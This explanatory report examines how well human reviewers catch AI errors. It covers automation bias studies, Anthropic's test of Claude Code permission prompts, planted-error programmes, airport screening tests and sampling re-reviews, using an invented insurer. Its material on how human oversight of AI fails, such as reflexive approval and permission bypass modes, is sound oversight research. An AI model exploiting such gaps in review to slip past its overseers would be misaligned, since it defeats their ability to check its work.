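Automation bias leads people into two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search software for security flaws. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. At the insurer, a reviewer might uphold the AI's refusal of a valid claim, or pay a fraudulent claim because the AI raised no concern. In both cases, the log would show that the reviewer approved the AI's output.

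Reviewers can miss an AI's error because of automation bias or because the case is hard even without an AI. Suppose 80 of 100 reviewers would judge a claim correctly on their own, but only 50 do so after seeing a wrong recommendation. The catch rate is 50 percent. Automation bias accounts for 30 of the 50 failures, and the other 20 reviewers would have been wrong anyway. An auditor checking whether review protects claimants needs the catch rate, while the 30-point drop is more useful to whoever designs the reviewers' screen.

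A high rate of adopting wrong AI answers doesn't necessarily mean that the AI made people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. People who saw the model's outputs adopted wrong answers more often than not. That rate can overstate automation bias, because many of them would probably have been wrong on their own. On those 76 questions, people who saw the model's top two answers scored about 5 points higher than people without help, a difference that could be chance. Organisations that send only uncertain outputs to a person may be sending the ones people find hardest to correct.

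In an older experiment, radiologists rated mammograms much more accurately when the AI's suggestion was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The right suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so these gaps may overstate the harm from the wrong ones.

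*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task that people can do well alone. In the first experiment, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI's diagnosis appeared above each of 60 samples. The AI was wrong on the ten samples with 40 percent dark cells and right on all the others, including the ten with 60 percent. The students then classified more samples without the AI.

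| What students heard about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on mirror-image samples | Errors on the first type after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |

The last two groups received the same information, but emphasising the errors seemed to make students more cautious. The evidence for this is modest, since the only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, in the second half of the trials with the AI. In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the affected samples from about 30 to 17 percent. In a third experiment, people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

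The last column of the table shows that some students kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers had turned the AI off. A reviewer who has worked with a system for months may therefore not be a fully independent judge of its outputs, which matters when an auditor wants someone to re-examine past decisions.

Some experiments report much lower figures, partly because they count something different. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, found automation bias at a rate of about 7 percent. The rate can be this low even when reviewers catch few of the AI's errors, if the AI is usually right. If an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and leads people into seven errors they would otherwise have avoided, the bias affects 7 percent of all cases but 70 percent of the cases the AI got wrong. The study also found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but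 there were few instances to compare, and the errors seemed to become more severe.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve individual actions, such as running a command, so a long session can involve dozens of small reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how closely people read these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

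143 of the testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent (95 percent Wilson confidence interval: 11.6 to 15.8 percent). Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results don't have the clustering problem that arises when an auditor checks many records from one reviewer.

The same design makes it impossible to tell whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads one prompt in seven. The insurer's 17 percent catch rate comes from three careful reviewers and seventeen careless ones, and giving each reviewer a single wrong recommendation would not have reliably distinguished the two groups.

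Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is a likely explanation, but the two groups were different people, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the timing at random.

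Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's logs. The company thinks this suggests many users are clicking by reflex. The experiment supports this, but the approval rate is weak evidence by itself because most commands are probably safe. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous and users rejected all of the dangerous ones instead of 13.6 percent, the overall rejection rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

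Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They probably see fewer plans than command prompts, and they can compare a plan with what they want without working out what a line of code does. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans.

Many actions run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permissions. The 97 percent approval rate therefore covers only the actions that users were asked to approve.

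The experiment has other limits. Testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a real user would. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. It also isn't clear how much programming experience they had. The article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it was using the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default.

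### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors did somewhat better at checking AI-drafted messages, though they still missed most of the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

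Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a mistyped drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Only five physicians flagged the last error.

For each of the four errors, at least 65 percent of physicians missed the error, but no more than 45 percent sent the faulty draft unedited. So at least 20 percent edited the draft and left the error in. A log would count those edits as overrides. An auditor who treated them as evidence of careful review would be crediting edits that left a patient with dangerous advice.

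All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation measures their catch rate but not how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, catch rates could be even lower in ordinary work, where errors may be rarer. In the simulation, 22 percent of the drafts were wrong, compared with 2 percent of the insurer's recommendations.

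Clinicians may rewrite most of what an AI drafts for reasons unrelated to errors. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch rollout who sent 919 messages. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58 percent of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 messages, about a quarter of the total. Much of this rewriting may have been to improve the tone or add personal details.

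### An AI that became less reliable

Besides catching individual errors, a reviewer may need to notice when a system that used to work well stops working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90 percent to 60, then 50 and finally zero.

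According to Neely, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5 percent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5 percent) said so when the researchers asked directly.

If the AI was wrong on every case in the last stage, as zero reliability implies, every correct answer was an override and the catch rate was about 58 percent. That is much better than in the Claude Code study, but poor for an AI that is always wrong, because someone who noticed the pattern could at least have stopped trusting it.

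A log could have revealed the failure even though most of the physicians didn't report it. In the first stage, a physician could disagree with the AI only when at least one of them was wrong. The physicians were wrong about 19 percent of the time and the AI 10 percent, so they disagreed on at most 29 percent of cases. In the last stage they disagreed on at least 58 percent, so the override rate at least doubled. An organisation watching that rate across all 48 physicians would have had good reason to investigate. Neely says the researchers also recommend monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

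The trial tested only one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 percent of the participants were still in training. The AI failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A slower decline would probably be harder for a reviewer to notice, and the override rate would rise more gradually.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Organisations can ask reviewers to reach their own decision before they see the AI's, as some hospitals require of the second nurse in a double-check. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case first. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this practice reduced over-reliance on AI.

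In the heart-sound trial, according to Neely, the group that judged before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall, and in the last stage it was less accurate than the group that saw the answer first (52 percent versus 65 percent). The trial is too small to show that judging first is harmful, but it is a reason not to assume that the method works everywhere. A physician who is unsure of a faint murmur may still defer to the AI after writing down a tentative answer.

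Trials of diagnosis with language models are more encouraging about AI assistance in general. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. But good average performance doesn't show how people handle the AI's mistakes, because the benefit of right answers can outweigh the harm from wrong ones.

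When people commit to an answer first, researchers can count how often they abandon it for a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studied people at the United States Military Academy and members of the public, and reported rates of 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. These figures cover only errors of commission, so they exclude people who started with the wrong answer and kept it because the AI agreed.

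In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found that experts could often recognise bad AI scores after judging for themselves. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten criteria. They then saw an AI's scores, into which the researchers had inserted 26 errors, and marked how far they agreed with each score. Given one inserted error and one sound score picked at random, the experts' agreement ratings would identify the error 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

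That is useful discrimination, but the conditions were favourable. Each inserted score differed from the AI's original by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. They also told the experts to verify the scores instead of copying them. Every expert judged first, so we can't tell from the experiment how much judging first contributed.

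### Recommendations that discriminate

Human review can fail in ways other than automation bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that reviewers often disagreed with the AI but didn't reliably correct its bias. The researchers, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants.

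One group worked without an AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades favoured an applicant by two points, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore or override a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

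The AI still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic AI. A weak influence can bias the overall result if it shifts many decisions in the same direction.

Reviewers in this experiment, like those at the invented insurer, overrode the AI without reliably correcting it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

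The experiment was a demanding test of oversight because the participants had a financial reason to follow the biased system. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant added numbers or how much money the applicant returned in a trust game, and following either AI would have earned most of them more. They earned nothing for preventing discrimination. In later interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A company that rewards its reviewers for speed or profit might see similar behaviour.

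Another experiment found that people followed a biased AI more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral or racially biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so an auditor reading the files for individual decisions could not have called a choice among them wrong. The bias appears only when someone compares choices across many candidates.

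### Why some reviews worked better

Reviewers have caught more errors when they could easily compare the output with something reliable. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Six physicians each edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment. One error is too few to estimate a general catch rate, but this one was a specific claim that physicians could check against the patient's records.

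In a randomised trial of AI-drafted feedback for medical students, *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, instructors also corrected most of the errors. However, the drafts contained few errors, and the researchers treated this result as exploratory. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a dictation study that found a larger effect, with human review reducing clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

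The same review points out that missing information is harder to spot than incorrect information, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. This may be why so few physicians flagged the reply about the child's diabetic emergency. The advice on stomach bugs could look reasonable to someone who wasn't thinking about diabetes.

Links to evidence can make checking faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check whether a creditor's court filing meets the requirements for a judgment against someone who hasn't responded. An AI assistant gave them its findings with citations to the filing. Compared with people working without it, they made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed, 47 percent fewer about the last payment and the time limit for suing, and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked 24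 to 34 percent faster.

Citations seem to offer less protection against wrong advice when they don't settle the question. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions without and with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 percent without it to 82.6 percent with it. When the model's advice came with a source they judged supportive, physicians accepted correct advice 77 percent of the time, up from 34, but resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time, down from 92. Some may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them, so the figures don't prove that the citations caused the whole change.

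A reviewer can check an AI's figure against the balance in a court filing, but confirming that a medical article is accurate and relevant doesn't show that the advice is right for the patient. *Trusting the Tool* explains this difference by citing research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An auditor would benefit from finding out what a reviewer must do to check a typical output and how long that takes.

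A little extra work can also discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This supports the concern about systems where reviewers have to write a reason only when they override the AI.

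*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done on a computer. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Reviewers of the court filings also became faster, but they made far fewer errors. An auditor who had only the review times would see an improvement in both cases.

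## Planting known errors in a working review queue

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate in everyday work by planting AI outputs it knows are wrong in the live queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and counting how many they override. Anthropic's test of Claude Code users planted one dangerous command per session, so it couldn't show which testers were careful. A series of planted errors for each reviewer can show this. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists a version of this method, "mystery shopping", in its *Human review* guidance as one option for making sure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

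### Building and inserting the cases

The organisation starts by listing the kinds of mistakes its AI makes, using complaints, appeals and errors that reviewers have already corrected. At the insurer, the list might include a misread invoice total, a payment for excluded damage, and a recommendation that doesn't account for a document in the file.

The planted errors should include missing information as well as visible mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a reader can check a fabricated citation against the record, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing tools. The seven errors that every tool missed were all deletions. Human reviewers might do better, but a test made up only of visible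 mistakes would probably overstate their catch rate.

The cases also have to look real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a crime laboratory in Houston submitted 973 disguised test cases to its own analysts between 2015 and 2018. A separate quality division studied the packaging, offence types and wording of real requests, then copied them. It used invented names, real police case numbers and the names of real officers, with their permission. The division told each officer about the case so they wouldn't give it away if an analyst called with a question. The insurer could copy closed claims, change the personal details and give each one a new claim number and a wrong recommendation in the AI's usual style.

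Someone who did not write the answer key should then check it. In one Houston case, the quality division expected a sample to contain only cocaine, but the analyst also reported methamphetamine. The division had contaminated the sample while preparing it, so the analyst was right.

The queue also needs some test cases in which the AI is right, because a reviewer who overrides everything will catch every planted error. Companies that pay people to label data often use similar test items with known answers. Dong and colleagues report that the experts who checked an AI's scores for teaching videos disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the sound scores. At those rates, the insurer's reviewers would overturn about eleven correct recommendations for every error they corrected.

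Staff can be told that the programme exists, but not which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms*, a later paper about the Houston laboratory, warns that announced tests may inflate accuracy. It also helps to keep similar test cases apart. Two Houston drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample at the same time and recognised the test when they saw nearly identical results.

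Before inserting any plants, the insurer must make sure that neither an approval nor an override can take effect, since either could trigger a payment. It could keep a list of planted claim numbers hidden from reviewers and program the payments system to hold those claims. It should also keep the plants out of customer letters, fraud databases, performance statistics and the data used to retrain the AI. Houston limited its fake fingerprints to a local database and used an internal list of DNA profiles to keep test samples out of the national database. At the end of each day, someone should compare the plants inserted with those withdrawn.

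The scoring rule has to define in advance what counts as a catch. An override should count only if it corrects the planted error, since some of the physicians who edited faulty replies to patients left the dangerous advice in. Houston reports satisfactory results for all 901 cases that analysts finished by the end of 2018. But in one of them, a supervisor and an analyst had both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing. The case still counted as satisfactory because drug cases were scored on whether the analyst reported the expected substance.

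### Twenty plants for each reviewer

Suppose the insurer gives each of its twenty reviewers 20 planted errors over a quarter and sets a pass mark of 16. If a reviewer has the same chance c of catching each plant, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of catching exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) c^k (1 − c)^(20 − k), for k from 16 to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants out of 20.

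| True catch rate | Average number caught | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 96% |
| 80% | 16 | 63% |
| 70% | 14 | 24% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 4% | 0.8 | practically zero |

If the planted errors are as hard to catch as the AI's own, the three careful reviewers will probably pass and the other seventeen will certainly fail. The log could not distinguish the two groups because their override rates were the same. The test is less reliable for reviewers near the pass mark. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors still passes about a quarter of the time.

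Twenty plants are enough to sort reviewers but too few to measure any one reviewer's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 18 could have a true catch rate from about 68 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The team's rate is more precise. Reviewers would catch about 68 of the 400 plants, or 17 percent, and repeated tests would usually give a result within about 2 percentage points of that.

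Results by error type are more informative for groups of reviewers than for individuals. With four types of error, each reviewer sees only five planted errors of each type. Catching all five shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the reviewer's catch rate for that type is above 55 percent. If the three careful reviewers together catch all 15, the lower limit rises to 82 percent, assuming they are equally good. If even these reviewers miss a type of error, the screen or the instructions may need to change.

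The sample-size formula for clean records also works for plants, with each missed plant counted as a deviation. If a reviewer catches all 59 plants, we can be 95 percent confident that their catch rate is above 95 percent. One miss reduces that lower limit to about 92 percent. This standard is strict, because a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would catch all 59 only about once in 500 attempts.

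Encountering 59 natural errors would take far longer, because at the AI's 2 percent error rate a reviewer would have to go through about 2,950 recommendations, or a quarter and a half of work. Someone would then have to work out which ones were wrong.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends tracking the catch rate for planted faults over time as an indicator of vigilance, alongside the override rate and the machine's measured error rate. A fall in the catch rate would be informative even if the override rate stayed at 3 percent. The auditor has to remove the planted faults from the log before calculating the override rate, or the careful reviewers' rate will appear to rise from 3 to almost 4 percent.

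### Why people miss rare errors

People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured it in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

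The radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. However, as the researchers point out, one would expect them to try harder with what seemed to be real patients.

Part of the explanation is that a suspicious detail is less likely to indicate an error when errors are rare. Suppose an unusual date on an invoice is ten times as common in claims the AI got wrong as in claims it got right. If half of all recommendations were wrong, the odds of an error in a claim with an unusual date would be 10 to 1. If 2 percent are wrong, the odds are only 10 to 49, a probability of 17 percent. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible would therefore override the AI on such a claim when errors are common and approve it when they are rare. This makes sense if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but not if, for example, a missed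 cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second look.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but they were not consistently worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. All the tasks were visual searches, so the effect may be larger or smaller for people reading insurance claims.

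People may also stop looking too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that repeatedly answering "absent" can become a physical habit, so people respond before finding the target. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on 97 percent of recommendations could easily develop the same habit.

For this reason, a training-day test in which half the claims are wrong would probably overstate the catch rate. Too many plants in the live queue could do the same. At the insurer, 20 plants per reviewer raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2 to 3 percent. Houston aimed for test cases equal to 5 percent of its caseload. At that rate, the insurer would plant 100 per reviewer, and if all of them were errors, the share of wrong recommendations would rise to 6.7 percent.

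Feedback also affects the catch rate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen and found more of them when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a target and revealed it afterwards. Caruso and colleagues, however, found that feedback after every trial was associated with a stronger bias towards answering "absent". The results are compatible because feedback on every case mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, while feedback on plants alone makes errors seem more common. An auditor measuring the ordinary catch rate should withhold results until the round is over, but a manager who wants reviewers to improve should tell them promptly about missed plants.

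### Threat images and covert tests at airports

Many airports routinely plant errors with a system called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the screener reports it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to take remedial training and pass a test before they resume screening.

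Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88 percent of projected threat images. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. After a correction for the sample's extra missed images, 34 percent had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

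If screeners had caught every one of those images because it looked fake, they would have caught (88 − 34) / 66, or 82 percent, of the rest. The real effect is probably smaller, because the raters had time to look for flaws and judged only 14 percent of the images to look artificial in general. The problem was also concentrated in trays of loose items, where 65 percent of images had a flaw or an unlikely scenario, compared with 8 percent for bags.

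According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), staff at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers in the United States, may replace a test image that nearly everyone catches and reconsider one that people often miss, in case it is unrealistically hard. Nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results in 2013, so a national catch rate would have left them out. Some had switched the system off because it didn't work with new X-ray machines.

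A projected image tests only whether the screener can read an X-ray, while a covert test has someone try to carry a forbidden object through the whole checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported leaked results from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general showing that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. Government officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. In one test, a metal detector went off, but staff missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back during the pat-down that followed.

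Three catches in 70 tests is a rate of 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 12 percent if the tests were independent. The rate reflects more than the screeners' performance. The inspector general, John Roth, could not discuss the classified results in public, but he told a Senate committee that the failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error (Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). He also said that auditors without special training ran the tests at eight airports, whereas news reports referred to "red teams" and dozens of airports. In a later round, the checkpoints failed more than half the time, according to Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*.

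The insurer could plant a wrong recommendation in the queue to test the reviewer. It could also submit a fictitious claim through the public website, which would test the reviewer, the AI and the rules that send claims to a person. If the fictitious claim led to a wrong payment, the insurer would have to trace which part failed.

The choice of tester matters too. The TSA's local staff ran thousands of covert tests a year, often with role players from other government agencies. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than the earlier results had suggested. TSA officials thought local testers had struggled to keep the tests secret, and some airports had trouble finding role players the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with the airports more often.

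### Errors nobody thought to plant

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors that were planted. In the letter-search experiments, Becker and colleagues found that the extra trials helped mainly with targets like the ones in those trials. A programme that always plants misread invoices may therefore report a rising catch rate while its reviewers get better only at catching misread invoices.

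The best remedy is to take new plants from errors that actually happened, especially ones that reviewers missed. As a check, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. If the insurer's careful reviewers missed 10 percent of both, the ratio would be 1. If they missed 30 percent of the AI's own errors and still 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio would be 3, and the planted-error score would greatly overstate how well they catch the AI's errors. Ghanem takes a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the system fail on the same cases, though it could also mean that the plants are too easy. The calculation requires a sample of natural errors, which the insurer would have to find through a second review.

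### Reviewers who recognise the plants

Houston's analysts identified 51 test cases, or about 6 percent of those meant to be secret. Some paperwork looked too neat to have been written by a police officer, so the quality division's staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

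The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each test they identify and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. They also have to explain what gave the test away, which helps the quality division make better tests. The reward made analysts unusually alert to the programme, but it is still better to know which plants were obvious. The insurer could add a "suspected test" button and report the catch rate with and without the cases flagged with it.

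### Cost, trust and harm

Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. The insurer doesn't need to buy blood samples, but 400 plants would take 400 hours a quarter if each took an hour to build and check. Giving each case to five reviewers would cut the number of cases to 80, but colleagues would be more likely to compare notes. The plants would add only 1 percent to the reviewers' workload.

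The money spent on planting errors might do more good elsewhere if the aim is to catch errors rather than measure how many of them reviewers catch. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

Secret tests can also damage trust, particularly if managers use them to punish people. Managers can still tell reviewers about the programme without revealing which cases are planted. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study had consented in writing, and none reported recognising a planted case in the clinic. The insurer should also allow for bad luck, since each careful reviewer has about a 4 percent chance of failing the 20-plant test, and there is a 12 percent chance that at least one of the three fails. Requiring two failed rounds before any disciplinary action would cut each careful reviewer's risk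 of being disciplined through bad luck to about 0.2 percent.

Plants can do real harm if they leave the review queue and are acted on. If the payments system failed to hold 1 percent of the insurer's 400 plants, four wrong decisions would go out each quarter. With invented claimants and dummy bank details, this would mostly waste staff time. If the insurer had altered live claims, four real customers could receive wrongful refusals, so it should build plants only from copies. In urgent work, staff also need to learn that a case is a test before they divert help from someone who needs it. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned that a case was a test when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

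## Re-reviewing a sample and comparing outcomes

To find the mistakes an AI actually makes, and not just the ones someone thought to plant, an organisation has to ask a knowledgeable person to decide some of the same cases again. Auditors call this reperformance and rank it as the strongest kind of test. It is expensive, and it works well only when experts mostly agree on the right answer.

### What the re-reviewer may see

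American courts have written precise rules for re-review in disputes over documents. In a civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the files the other side is entitled to, and teams of people, often helped by software, search huge collections to find them. The other side wants to know how much the search missed. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a test using 3,000 documents, some from the pile the search had marked as relevant and some from the pile it had rejected. A lawyer who knows the subject classifies them all again without seeing the earlier decisions. Documents from the two piles are mixed together, because knowing that one came from the rejected pile would give the lawyer a strong hint about the answer.

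The insurer could use much the same design. The re-reviewer should see the claim file and the policy as they stood on the day of the decision, but not the reviewer's name, decision or written reason. It is best to hide the AI's recommendation too, since automation bias can affect even experts. The re-reviewer decides the claim from scratch, and someone else compares the answer with the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's decision. Both comparisons are necessary because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

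The court allowed lawyers who had worked on the original search to do the re-review. The insurer should at least exclude anyone who handled the claim, and preferably anyone who has used the AI for months and may have started making the same mistakes.

The re-reviewer must not know how the case turned out either. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a study in which radiologists re-read mammograms that had been passed as clear, all from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41 percent of the mammograms when they didn't know about the diagnosis and in 75 percent when they did. An expert who knows that a claimant later went to court would probably find more mistakes in the file, and many of those findings would be unfair to the original reviewer.

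### Sampling approvals and overrides separately

The auditor's original 60 log entries are too few for this purpose. Reviewers wrongly approved 664 of the insurer's 40,000 recommendations, or 1.66 percent, so a random sample of 60 contains one such case on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.9834^60, or 37 percent, so an expert could easily re-review all 60 and find no wrong approvals. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can likewise make an imperfect search look perfect, and that people who evaluate their own work have an incentive to keep the sample small.

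A better plan is to sample the overrides and the approvals separately. Suppose an expert re-reviews 300 of the insurer's 1,200 overrides and 600 of its 38,800 approvals:

| | Overrides | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the log | 1,200 | 38,800 |
| Entries re-reviewed | 300 | 600 |
| Wrong AI recommendations found | 34 | 10 |
| Log entries each sampled case represents | 4 | 64.7 |
| Estimated wrong recommendations in the log | 136 | 647 |

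The 34 wrong recommendations among the overrides are errors that reviewers caught, and the 10 among the approvals are errors they missed. The estimated catch rate is:

136 / (136 + 647) = 17%

This is correct to the nearest percentage point. The scaling is necessary because the expert re-reviewed a quarter of the overrides but only about one approval in 65. An auditor who added up the sample without scaling would find that reviewers caught 34 of 44 errors and report a catch rate of 77 percent.

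The estimate is still imprecise because it depends on only ten missed errors. At 95 percent confidence, 10 in 600 is compatible with about 310 to 1,180 missed errors in the log, which puts the catch rate between roughly 10 and 30 percent. Uncertainty from the overrides sample widens that range only slightly. To estimate the catch rate to within 5 percentage points either side, the expert would have to re-review all 1,200 overrides and about 1,800 approvals. At 20 minutes a claim, that would take 1,000 hours, compared with 300 hours for the original 900 claims. When natural errors are this rare, measuring the catch rate with planted errors takes less time.

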